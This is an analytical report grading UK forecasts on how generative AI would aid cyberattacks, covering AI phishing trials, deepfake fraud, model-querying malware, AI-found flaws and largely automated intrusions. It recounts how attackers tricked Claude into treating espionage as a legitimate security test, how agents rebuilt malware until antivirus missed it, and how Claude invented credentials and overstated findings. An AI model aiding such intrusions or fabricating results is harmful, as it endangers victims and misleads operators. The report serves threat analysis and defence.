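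A much larger trial came out in 2026. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent phishing emails to 7,741 people at a university as part of its security training. Everyone had received training material beforehand and knew to expect fake phishing emails at some point. The researchers compared emails written by people and by AI, and emails that were the same for everyone with emails tailored to the recipient. These are the shares who clicked:

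| | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same email for everyone | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Tailored to the recipient | 24.2% | 10.0% |

Mass emails written by AI drew no more clicks than those written by people. The comparison used only one email of each kind, a fake password reset written by a person and a fake survey invitation written by AI, so it isn't conclusive. But it casts doubt on the idea that better spelling and grammar alone make phishing much more dangerous.

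The results for tailored emails show throughput uplift, with little sign of capability uplift. A senior researcher got more than twice the click rate of AI, using the same information about each target, but needed nearly 12 hours to prepare 100 emails, or about 29 minutes of skilled work per click. The AI emails cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click. An attacker with a few important targets and a good writer would do better without AI, but one who wants to send a personal email to everyone in a large organisation can now do so for about a hundred dollars.

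Czybik and colleagues report that AI tailoring almost tripled the click rate. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from one of the institutes involved, gives the increase as 2.4 times. The two figures seem to use different baselines, since the tailored email's 10.0% click rate is 2.7 times the rate for the generic AI email and 2.4 times the rate for the human-written one.

Both figures may be too high. The tailored emails went only to people with public information online, whereas many recipients of the generic emails had none. Among recipients of the generic AI email who had such information, between 5.6% and 7.6% clicked, depending on how much they had. Among similar people, then, tailoring raised the click rate by well under a factor of two. It helped least with the people who had the most information online, apparently because the models wrote vaguer emails when given detailed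 profiles.

Real attackers may also do better than the researchers did. BIFOLD points out that the researchers used simple models running on their own computers, and that the participants had received security training and knew about the exercise. The university exempted the emails from its spam filter, but this probably gave the researchers little advantage, because the filter flagged only one of the 3,949 that Czybik and colleagues ran through it.

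Two smaller studies provide less evidence than their titles suggest. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, 12 of whom (11%) clicked on a link. The trial included no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made anyone more likely to click. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written emails with real phishing emails, and people found the AI-written ones less suspicious. For ethical reasons, the researchers asked only how suspicious the emails looked, so the study doesn't show whether people would have clicked.

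### The Arup fraud

The trials cover only written messages, but AI can also imitate faces and voices. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with what appeared to be senior colleagues. They were deepfakes, realistic fake video and audio made with AI. The employee then transferred about $25 million to the fraudsters. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists the use of AI in this case as confirmed.

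The Arup fraud is better evidence of uplift than most disclosures. Fraudsters were impersonating bosses by email long before ChatGPT, and the same people might have tricked Arup that way. But they could hardly have staged a video meeting with familiar faces without AI, and a video call removes the doubts that a strange email leaves. This is only one case, though, and such frauds don't always work. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists fake-executive approaches to LastPass, WPP, Ferrari and Wiz in the same year only as attempts.

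### AI-written phishing in real inboxes

Field data show how widely attackers use AI to write emails, but not how many more victims they get as a result. Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda studied unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes how they trained software to recognise AI-written emails, treating emails from before ChatGPT as human-written.

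Researchers estimated that AI was writing at least 51% of spam by April 2025, but only about 14% of business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment. The second figure matters more for the NCSC's forecast because business email compromise depends on convincing a particular person, while spam is mostly a nuisance. Barracuda therefore described the use of AI in advanced attacks as "at an earlier stage".

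This AI writing may also have little effect. Hao, the study's lead author, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to reduce typos and grammatical errors "rather than altering attack strategies". Hao thought this could make the emails more convincing, but Czybik and colleagues' result for generic emails gives some reason to doubt that, at least for mass phishing.

Attackers seem to value the help. Google Threat Intelligence Group found in 2025 that sellers advertised support for phishing in almost every notable AI tool on criminal forums. By the end of that year, Google Cloud was describing language models as "essential tools" that government-backed hackers used to do research, choose targets and quickly produce phishing messages. Advertisements and heavy use are weak evidence of results, but hackers presumably wouldn't keep using a tool that only slowed them down.

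### Was phishing the main gain?

The NCSC's claim has two parts. The first, that AI would make social engineering more effective, had clearly come true by the deadline of 24 January 2026. Tailored emails had become cheap enough for attackers to send to thousands of people, and deepfakes had made some new frauds possible. The gain was smaller than many 2023 warnings implied, but the NCSC's test doesn't require a particular size.

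The second part, that AI would help more with social engineering than with any other stage, is harder to judge, but it was probably true until about mid-2025. Trials had found significant gains in phishing, while RAND's experiment with 2025 models found mostly insignificant differences on complete attack chains.

Even then, hackers seemed to be using AI more for code than for phishing. Help with code came first in Google's list of what state-backed groups wanted from Gemini, and among the accounts that Anthropic banned, tool development was the most common activity while phishing was declining. This doesn't settle the question, because how often hackers use AI for a task doesn't show how much it helps them. But the extortion cases of 2025 and the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed that November, in which AI carried out much of the intrusion, also came before the deadline. In those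 cases AI replaced far more skilled work than it does by drafting an email.

The claim was therefore partly right at the deadline. Someone judging it by the typical attacker of January 2026, rather than the most advanced, could reasonably call it right, because attacks by agents were still rare. That argument is much weaker as of December 2026, because agents have since become common in reported attacks and an agent solved every challenge in the follow-up to RAND's trial. The claim is still partly right, because AI continues to make phishing more effective.

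### When use stopped being limited

Cantos and colleagues thought attackers used AI mostly for social engineering, which was not quite right. In the disclosures of 2024 and January 2025, coding and research came up at least as often as phishing.

By 17 August 2025, investigators had still found few intrusions in which AI did more than help with social engineering, which is the test for this forecast. Most of the coding and research in the early disclosures was preparation that nobody had tied to a particular break-in. Mandiant's investigations of breaches in 2025 also support this, though not conclusively. The forecast was right at its deadline and would also have been right with a one-year deadline.

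The forecast of limited early use was only just right, though. In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw malware query a language model in a live operation for the first time, when APT28 used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. Of the five AI-related malware programs the group listed that November, three had appeared in real operations and two were experiments. The group dated the shift to using such malware in operations to "within the last year". Google Cloud noted that the same analysts had found mostly productivity gains as recently as January.

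The date also depends on what "limited" means. If it refers to the number of groups using AI, the forecast stopped being true during 2024, when Gemini alone had users among state-backed hackers from more than 20 countries. If it refers to what AI did during intrusions, as in Mandiant's forecast, the best estimate is the second half of 2025. Judged at a three-year deadline in August 2026, the forecast would have been wrong. It is certainly wrong as of December 2026, since AI did some of the attack work itself in 79 of the 177 attacks that *AI Hacking Incidents* lists for the year.

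## Grading the forecasts on malware and software flaws

The UK government and the NCSC both worried less about AI-made malware and exploits than about phishing. None of their cautious claims had clearly proved wrong by their deadlines around the turn of 2026, but most have proved wrong since then.

| Claim | At the deadline | As of December 2026 | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals won't make novel malware (UK government) | Right | Wrong | Speed |
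| Organised crime gains little in malware and exploits (NCSC) | Impossible to judge | Wrong | Speed |
| Evasive malware needs a model trained on exploits (NCSC) | Impossible to judge | Wrong | Mechanism |
| Flaw discovery is immature (UK government) | Right | Wrong | Speed |
| AI helps with flaws, but experts remain essential (NCSC) | Right | Partly right | Speed |

All the forecasts got the direction right, since even the most cautious predicted that AI would help attackers a little. The verdicts on organised crime and evasive malware depend on how strictly one reads the NCSC's wording.

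### Malware that queries a model

Most attackers who use AI for malware have a model help them write the program before the attack, and the finished program runs without the model. This kind of help is common (about 69% of the accounts in Anthropic's study had used Claude to develop tools), but it often leaves few traces, and the malware may be entirely conventional.

Far fewer programs query a model while running on the victim's machine and carry out the code or commands it returns. This could help them evade antivirus software that recognises known code, because a model can write the same function differently each time. It could also let malware adapt to a machine that its developer knows nothing about. But the attacker depends on answers that may be wrong and on a model provider that can close the account.

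Google Threat Intelligence Group has followed this kind of malware most closely, in reports from November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026:

| Program | Google's report | What the model does | Used on victims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | November 2025 | Rewrites the malware's own code | No, experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | November 2025 | Writes scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | No, experimental |
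| PROMPTSTEAL | November 2025 | Writes commands that collect documents | Yes |
| QUIETVAULT | November 2025 | Looks for more passwords and keys to steal | Yes |
| HONESTCUE | February 2026 | Writes code that fetches further malware | None reported |
| PROMPTSPY | May 2026 | Decides where to tap on the victim's phone | None reported |

PROMPTFLUX had the most alarming design. One version prompted Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. But Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the developer had left features unfinished and that the malware could not yet compromise a device or network. PROMPTLOCK was the New York University prototype that ESET had mistaken for real ransomware.

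APT28, by contrast, kept working on PROMPTSTEAL after using it against Ukraine, and later samples were better disguised, so the group presumably found the program useful. QUIETVAULT stole credentials for GitHub and NPM, two services where programmers share code. It then searched victims' machines for more credentials using AI tools already installed there, so the attacker didn't need an account with a model provider. FRUITSHELL, the third program that Google had seen in real operations, contains text meant to mislead security products that use a model, but it doesn't query one itself.

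HONESTCUE, which Google first saw in September 2025, gets code from Gemini and runs it in memory, so this part of the malware leaves no file on disk for antivirus software to scan. Its request to Gemini looks harmless out of context, which makes it hard for a model's safeguards to catch. Google Threat Intelligence Group thought the program was probably a proof of concept by one person or a small group with limited sophistication. A single user had uploaded the samples to VirusTotal, possibly to test whether antivirus products would detect them.

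PROMPTSPY has a more ambitious design. It runs on Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the screen, and taps or swipes according to the model's response. ESET, which discovered it, reported that the malware used this ability to stop the phone from closing it. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that its operators could also give it other goals and remotely replace its Gemini account keys if Google blocked them. Screen layouts vary a lot between phone manufacturers, so a model could be a real improvement on a fixed list of taps. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store and described no victims.

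The programs became more capable between November 2025 and May 2026, but Google had seen only two of them query a model in real operations. Both were in the first report, and neither did anything that ordinary malware could not.

### Did criminals make anything new?

The UK government's forecast was right at its deadline. By 31 December 2025, nobody had reported a clear case of criminals using generative AI to make malware with new capabilities and deploying it successfully. PROMPTSTEAL belonged to a state-backed group, not criminals. PROMPTFLUX had file names typical of criminals who want to infect as many people as possible, but it didn't work. Security firms were looking for such malware, so the lack of reports is some evidence that there was none.

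The best counterexample to the forecast is QUIETVAULT, which used the victim's own AI tools to search for passwords and keys. That method was new, but thieves had long used malware for such searches. A grader would call the forecast wrong if they counted a new method as enough and assumed that the operators were criminals.

The verdict changed in November 2026, when Google described exploit_agent, a system its researchers had found on an exposed server. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that the system connects several AI agents, which compare the code of widely used programs before and after each security update. The agents infer which flaw the update fixed, write an exploit and run it against systems that don't yet have the update. Criminals have long had tools that run exploits automatically, but people had to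 write the exploits first.

*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the server also held data stolen from victims, though Google did not disclose how many organisations the attackers had broken into. The data suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google named no group or state, but one script on the server deleted backdoors that rival attackers had installed. This looks more like criminals competing for the same machines than like espionage, although spies sometimes remove rivals' backdoors too.

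The forecast is therefore wrong as of December 2026. Someone who uses "malware" only for programs that run on the victim's machine could still defend it, because exploit_agent runs on the attacker's. If the word also covers programs that run on the attacker's machine, the government's scepticism was justified for the period it covered but out of date within a year.

The NCSC's forecast for organised crime is harder to assess because its rating, "minimal uplift", describes how much criminals gained, not what they made. The NCSC gave the same rating to states below the top tier, where there is at least one suggestive case. In 2025 the Iranian group TEMP.Zagros moved from publicly available tools to custom malware, using Gemini for the research. Google Threat Intelligence Group called this an evolution in the group's capability, but the group might have managed it without AI. Using Gemini also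 hurt the group, because a script it asked Gemini to fix contained its server's address and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

For organised criminals, the evidence up to January 2026 shows plenty of use but no comparison with what the same gangs could have done without AI. If a model had saved a gang an hour of coding, the finished malware would look much the same to an investigator as if it had saved a month. The claim is impossible to judge at its deadline. (The unskilled seller who made ransomware with AI in 2025 is a better test of what novices gained.)

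"Minimal" is no longer accurate as of December 2026. According to the news site CyberInsider, Google found that one financially motivated attacker had used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. Google also believes AI helped another criminal group find a zero-day.

### Evasive malware without special training

The NCSC's argument that evasive malware needs a model trained on good examples of exploits was common at the time. In June 2024, the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre also expected AI-generated code to have a limited effect in the near term, partly because of gaps in the models' training data (CETaS 2024). It added that good malware has to balance stealth, security and functionality, which required strategic decisions that models couldn't yet make.

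The NCSC's claim is almost impossible to disprove as worded. Every large language model has probably been trained on a good deal of exploit code from the public internet, so whenever one produced evasive malware, a defender of the forecast could say that its training data had included exploits. But the NCSC also thought that most attackers lacked the necessary data, which implies that they would have to collect it and train a model themselves. This claim about who could make such malware can be tested.

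Attackers have mostly used models that other people trained. PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE both got their code from Gemini. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group also described CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malicious programs that suspected Russian groups had used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain large amounts of harmless code written by a language model, probably to hide the harmful part. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. In CANFAIL the model left comments identifying the unused blocks, which would help a person reading the code recognise them as filler.

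Good data about flaws still helps, but attackers can give it to an already trained model as reference material. Google saw hackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude that contains information on more than 85,000 real flaws, collected by a Chinese platform between 2010 and 2016. A model can use these examples to look for similar mistakes in new code without further training.

The claim was impossible to judge at its January 2026 deadline. PROMPTFLUX didn't work, HONESTCUE was probably only a test, and there was no evidence that either could get past a real victim's filters. As of December 2026, the practical claim is wrong. The NCSC was wrong about the mechanism, because attackers did not need their own model. The evidence could be stronger, since Google confirmed that attackers had deployed CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM but not that the filler code had helped either evade detection.

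### A criminal zero-day

The zero-day that Google disclosed in May 2026 is the best-documented case of criminals apparently using AI to find a new flaw. Several prominent criminals were planning together to attack many organisations at once. They had a program that exploited a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source, web-based tool for administering computers. The flaw let an attacker skip two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password. It was serious, but the attacker still needed a valid username and password.

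Google Threat Intelligence Group had "high confidence" that a model had helped the criminals both find the flaw and write the exploit. It did not believe they had used Gemini, so it had to rely on the exploit itself for evidence. The program had tutorial-like notes, a textbook layout and a made-up severity score. The score is perhaps the most convincing clue, because language models often invent such details, while a criminal has no obvious reason to invent an official-looking score for a flaw that nobody else knows about.

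Based on these clues, a model probably wrote the exploit. The type of flaw suggests that the model also found it. The tool's developer had written an exception into the login code that contradicted the rule requiring a second check. Conventional scanning programs look mainly for crashes and unsafe handling of data, and they tend to miss code that runs without errors but rests on a bad assumption. Language models are better at noticing such contradictions because they can compare what the code does with what the developer seems to have intended. An experienced human reviewer can do this too, so AI discovery is likely but not certain.

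The criminals may never have used the exploit. Google found it while they were still planning the attack, and worked with the tool's maker to fix the flaw. Google's announcement, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, says only that the discovery "may have prevented" the attack. This caution is sensible, since Google could hardly rule out that somebody had already tried the exploit on a few victims.

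### What defenders found

Defenders were already using AI to look for flaws before this case. Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters, built an AI agent called Big Sleep to do this. After finding its first flaw in real software, Big Sleep helped find another that attackers were about to exploit, and Google Threat Intelligence Group stopped them. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model focused on cybersecurity, in April 2026.

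Attackers were less advanced at the end of 2025, when the UK government's forecast came due. The Chinese group APT31 had used Gemini to analyse flaws and plan tests of specific American targets, and another Chinese group, UNC795, had tried to build an AI tool for inspecting code. Google Threat Intelligence Group had not seen state-backed hackers make a breakthrough by then. The government's description of flaw discovery as immature was therefore still right for attackers. Big Sleep had shown that this could soon change, and the description is now, in December 2026, clearly wrong.

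### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The biggest test of how dangerous AI-found flaws could be came on 21 October 2026, when the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The flaws, which security experts soon called PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run programs on a web server without logging in.

AI companies had reviewed PHP's code that summer. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the problem one of the most impactful in recent memory and saying that AI found it before attackers did. This gives AI a little too much credit. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) traces the history of one of the flaws to a security audit in 2024. PHP's developers argued for months about how to fix it without breaking other software, and the work kept stalling, partly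 because nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server.

AI mainly helped show how dangerous that flaw was. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers using AI turned the two-year-old bug into working exploits in two weeks. This matters more for the forecasts than who found the bug first. Large software projects have long lists of known bugs that nobody has fixed because they seem harmless, and attackers with similar models could search those lists for bugs to exploit.

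Many people expected the worst, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. Some Japanese banks also went offline. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes.

Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell mostly failed. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials told reporters none had worked. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online within days, but Otto writes that most did not work and that AI had probably written them.

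In an update to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, withdrew its claim that attackers had used the PHP flaws to get into a European government agency. That claim had been the first report of a major victim. The break-in was real, but Unit 42 could not confirm how the attackers had got in. It had also said that they reached password data within two hours and showed signs of using an AI agent.

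Good evidence that the flaws could be exploited outside a laboratory first appeared on 26 October. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on his decoy servers, whose configuration made them easy to attack. By then, the security firm Trail of Bits had built a much more reliable exploit that worked on ordinary configurations, and kept it private. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* quotes Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr, who gave "a firm 'No'" to the question of whether reliable, indiscriminate exploitation was happening.

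An attack had succeeded the day before, but nobody had reported it yet. On 28 October the Israeli security firm Dream disclosed that a suspected Chinese group had taken full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea by combining the PHP flaws with a flaw in Linux. Corvin (2026) puts the number at 24 in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*. Three of the servers belonged to a network affiliated with the US government, where the attackers then stole credentials.

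The attack was targeted. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that the attackers found about 19,000 firewalls of one brand on the internet and narrowed them down to 240 that suited their exploit and their choice of countries. They broke into about one in ten of those. The exploit was a custom version that matched no public one. Dream found Claude Code on the attackers' systems, along with a hacking tool set up to use two Chinese models, and the style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that AI had helped write them. The attackers evidently had help from AI, but they also seem to have been skilled themselves.

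On 23 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another PHP flaw had reopened the same route into servers. But in early December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted, which suggests that the feared mass attack had not happened. The rush to install fixes and take websites offline may have helped prevent it, so the outcome doesn't prove that the fears were unreasonable.

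### Do attackers still need experts?

The NCSC forecast that AI would help attackers find and exploit software flaws, but that human expertise would remain essential. Both predictions were correct at the forecast's deadline of 24 January 2026. In a May 2025 assessment, the NCSC was almost certain that attackers were already using AI to research flaws and develop exploits. Although this assessment comes from the forecaster itself, Google's reports on groups such as APT31 support it. The known users were mostly capable state-backed groups, and no one had shown that an attacker without expertise could use AI to find a new flaw.

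The first half of the forecast has become more obviously true since then. The North Korean group APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Google Threat Intelligence Group thought the collection of exploits this produced would have been impractical to manage without AI. Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI is a plausible cause of the increase, but the count doesn't show how attackers found the flaws, and better detection could account for some of the rise.

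The need for experts is now less clear. The many broken PHP exploits suggest that asking a model for an exploit still isn't enough when the flaw is difficult, and the exploits that worked best came from people with considerable skill. But exploit_agent could write and run exploits without a person directing each step. It works on flaws that the software maker has already fixed, which is much easier than finding new ones because the update shows where to look. As of September 2026, Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system to find and exploit zero-days against real targets, according to CyberInsider.

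The forecast is therefore partly right as of December 2026. Experts still seem to matter for new or difficult flaws, but attackers can increasingly do without them when a fix is public and victims are slow to install it. A large share of real attacks are of this kind. John Hultquist, now chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Matthews that most attackers were still going after "known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a larger scale.

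## Grading the forecasts on automated hacking

In October 2023 the UK government thought generative AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025. Three months later the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected AI to give "minimal uplift" in lateral movement to skilled attackers and no uplift to novices. An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 came close to refuting the first forecast and is the main evidence against the second.

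| Claim | At the deadline | As of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking won't be fully automated (UK government) | Right | Wrong |
| AI gives little or no help with lateral movement (NCSC) | Wrong | Wrong |

The verdict on lateral movement at the deadline is the least certain of the four, because it depends on how much one trusts Anthropic's account.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

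In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers misusing Claude Code and spent the next ten days investigating. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) names the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry responded that China does not support hacking. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

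Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins among the 30 targets. The press sometimes confused the two figures. For example, CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported at least 30 breaches.

The attackers had built a program that gave tasks to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results over several days. Anthropic describes this division of labour:

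| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Very little | Picked the targets and convinced Claude that it was helping with a legitimate security test |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Almost nothing |
| Breaking in | Found flaws, wrote exploits and checked whether they would work | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Lateral movement | Collected credentials, tried them on other systems and worked out what each one opened | Approved the use of stolen credentials and access to especially sensitive systems |
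| Stealing data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take |
| Afterwards | Documented the whole operation | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on ("tactical") work. It based this estimate on the number, speed and pattern of requests, but did not publish the calculation. At its peak, the campaign carried out several operations per second, faster than anyone could type them.

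In one example from the report, Claude spent 1–4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2–10 minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude spent 2–6 hours extracting a database, and a person spent 5–20 minutes on review. If shorter runs needed shorter reviews, people accounted for only 3–5% of the time in both examples. The overall estimate is higher, presumably because it includes choosing targets and setting up the campaign.

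However, these percentages measure how much work people did, not whether the attack could have succeeded without that work. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

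The approvals are harder to interpret. The attackers may have needed them because Claude was unreliable, which would mean full automation was still beyond them. Or they may not have wanted a program to decide by itself when to break into a foreign government, in which case they might have been able to automate the simpler attacks completely but chose not to.

### The dispute over Anthropic's account

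Many security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. Their most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised the MIT ransomware paper, made this complaint. A consultant known as Kostas T rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

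This was a reasonable complaint, because without indicators outsiders could not even confirm that the break-ins had happened. Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations and shared information with the authorities, but that didn't help anyone else. But indicators would have revealed much less about the role of AI, since a command looks the same on the victim's machine whether a person or a model sent it. MITRE has since added the campaign to its public catalogue, but the entry closely follows Anthropic's description, so it is not independent confirmation.

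Critics also pointed out that the attackers had used ordinary tools. Beaumont wrote that they "aren't inventing something new here". *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, a summary of the debate, reports that researchers thought AI agents were little better at automating attacks than hacking tools that had existed for decades. Defenders already knew how to detect the tools the attackers used.

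Anthropic's report also describes the tools as overwhelmingly open-source, with custom work only to connect them to Claude. This is evidence against the idea that AI made the group's methods more advanced, but it has little bearing on how automated the campaign was. An old scanning tool follows a fixed procedure, and a person decides what to do with the results. By Anthropic's account, Claude interpreted the results and usually took the next step itself.

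Some experts doubted Anthropic's claims about how attackers had used Claude. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports the objection of Dan Tentler, a security researcher who did not believe that attackers could get results from these models that other users couldn't. But the campaign's results were not very impressive. Most of the 30 targets apparently kept the attackers out, and Claude made the kinds of mistakes one would expect from Tentler's objection.

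The remaining objection was about Anthropic's motive. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a US senator who had reacted with alarm that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. LeCun was accusing Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to get rules that would favour it over its competitors, including Meta. Anthropic did stand to gain, and it used the report to argue that defenders should adopt AI. But a company that only wanted to advertise its model would probably have left out the invented credentials.

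The dispute matters little for the UK government's forecast. Both sides thought people had been necessary, and Anthropic told CyberScoop that effective AI-driven attacks still required skilled humans. If Anthropic exaggerated Claude's role, people did more of the work than it estimated, and the forecast was even further from being wrong. The dispute matters more for the NCSC's forecast, because the only evidence of how much Claude helped with lateral movement comes from Anthropic.

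Later disclosures have made Anthropic's account more plausible. Unit 42 found that knaithe, the Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek, had an agent that looked for targets, obtained exploits and started attacks without human intervention. This evidence comes from a different company and concerns a different model. It also partly supports the sceptics, because the confirmed damage came from attacks knaithe carried out by hand.

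Anthropic's much longer report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), does include indicators of compromise for several groups. Anthropic found that state services, criminals and lone activists had all adopted GTG-1002's way of working, in which AI does most of an attack and people supervise. This doesn't verify the figure of 80–90% for the original campaign, but anyone who argued in 2025 that agents could not do such work would struggle to defend that view now.

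### Malware that AI rebuilds when it is detected

The September report's most striking case is GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic linked it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group, based on public reporting. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. Anthropic disrupted it sometime between December 2025 and August 2026.

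The group used AI to research targets, set up and send phishing emails, see who fell for them, and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts, stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how the system was built. It also broke into a government technology authority in North Africa and took more than 300,000 national identity records.

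The operation stood out for how it maintained its malware. When antivirus companies learn to recognise a spy group's program, the group normally has to spend time and money having people work on a new version. GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. If one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the program until it was no longer detected, then prepared it for use against victims.

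This is better evidence against the NCSC's argument about evasive malware than CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, because these agents tested their work against real security products. The group used ordinary Claude models, not one it had trained on exploits. But Anthropic said only that capable attackers could now evade detection faster than defenders could respond "at least in theory", and it did not report how long the rebuilt versions stayed undetected.

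The operation automated the supporting work more completely than the break-ins. In the supporting work, people still chose whom to spy on, and stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. During the break-ins, Claude ran commands on victims' systems, collected credentials and moved through networks, but "under the actor's direction".

The group had compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used them to direct guests to malware. Microsoft described the same method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. Microsoft's description supports Anthropic's account of what the attackers did, though not necessarily its account of how much AI did for them.

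Anthropic found that people still set targets and reviewed the stolen data in all its cases. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) summarised this by saying that humans were often overseers rather than hands-on operators. These were the most notable cases of the period, and Anthropic warned that they were not typical of how people misuse Claude.

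### Google's threshold

Google was well placed to notice a fully automated attack, because it runs its own AI models and its Mandiant division investigates break-ins. *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that, as of April, attacks that were both fully agentic and on a mass scale had not yet been widely observed. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* noted that in early September 2026 Google still had not seen an attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish.

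That changed on 16 November, when Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Google's public announcement had a blunter title, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). The threshold in the report's title refers to exploit_agent, the system that turns security updates into exploits and runs them.

Otto reports that Google's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish without human involvement. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, was more specific in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), listing three steps that the attackers had automated: finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to gain access to organisations.

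Her list ends when the attacker gets in. The server also held stolen data and scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and installing backdoors. It is less clear whether AI or a person ran those scripts. People had set up the system, connected it to several models and presumably chosen its general direction, since the stolen data pointed to particular kinds of French websites.

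Google did not identify the operator. Comments in the code were in Russian, including instructions in a settings file for where to enter the keys for the AI services. This suggests that a Russian speaker wrote or used the system, though the author and the user may be different people.

Google's report has some of the same weaknesses as Anthropic's. Google sells AI-based security products and used the announcement to promote them. It also didn't disclose the number of victims. But two months earlier Google had reported seeing no such attack, which makes its change of mind more credible. Google also acknowledged that the new tools leave noisy traces that defenders can recognise and, as Matthews reports, that some of the AI-written exploits didn't work.

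Most of the other activity in Google's report was only partly automated. Attackers used CAIRN, a system of cooperating agents, for particular steps of an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Somebody else scanned organisations across Asia between late August and early October with a platform based on PentAGI, a freely available agent for security testing. Two weeks earlier, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) had advised defenders on "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using tools of this kind.

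### Was hacking fully automated by 2025?

This forecast was right. It would have been wrong if, by 31 December 2025, AI had done everything in at least one real attack after a person picked the target. GTG-1002 doesn't meet that test, because people approved several steps during the attacks and checked Claude's output. No better candidate from before the deadline has come to light, which is fairly good evidence that there wasn't one, because such an attack would be newsworthy.

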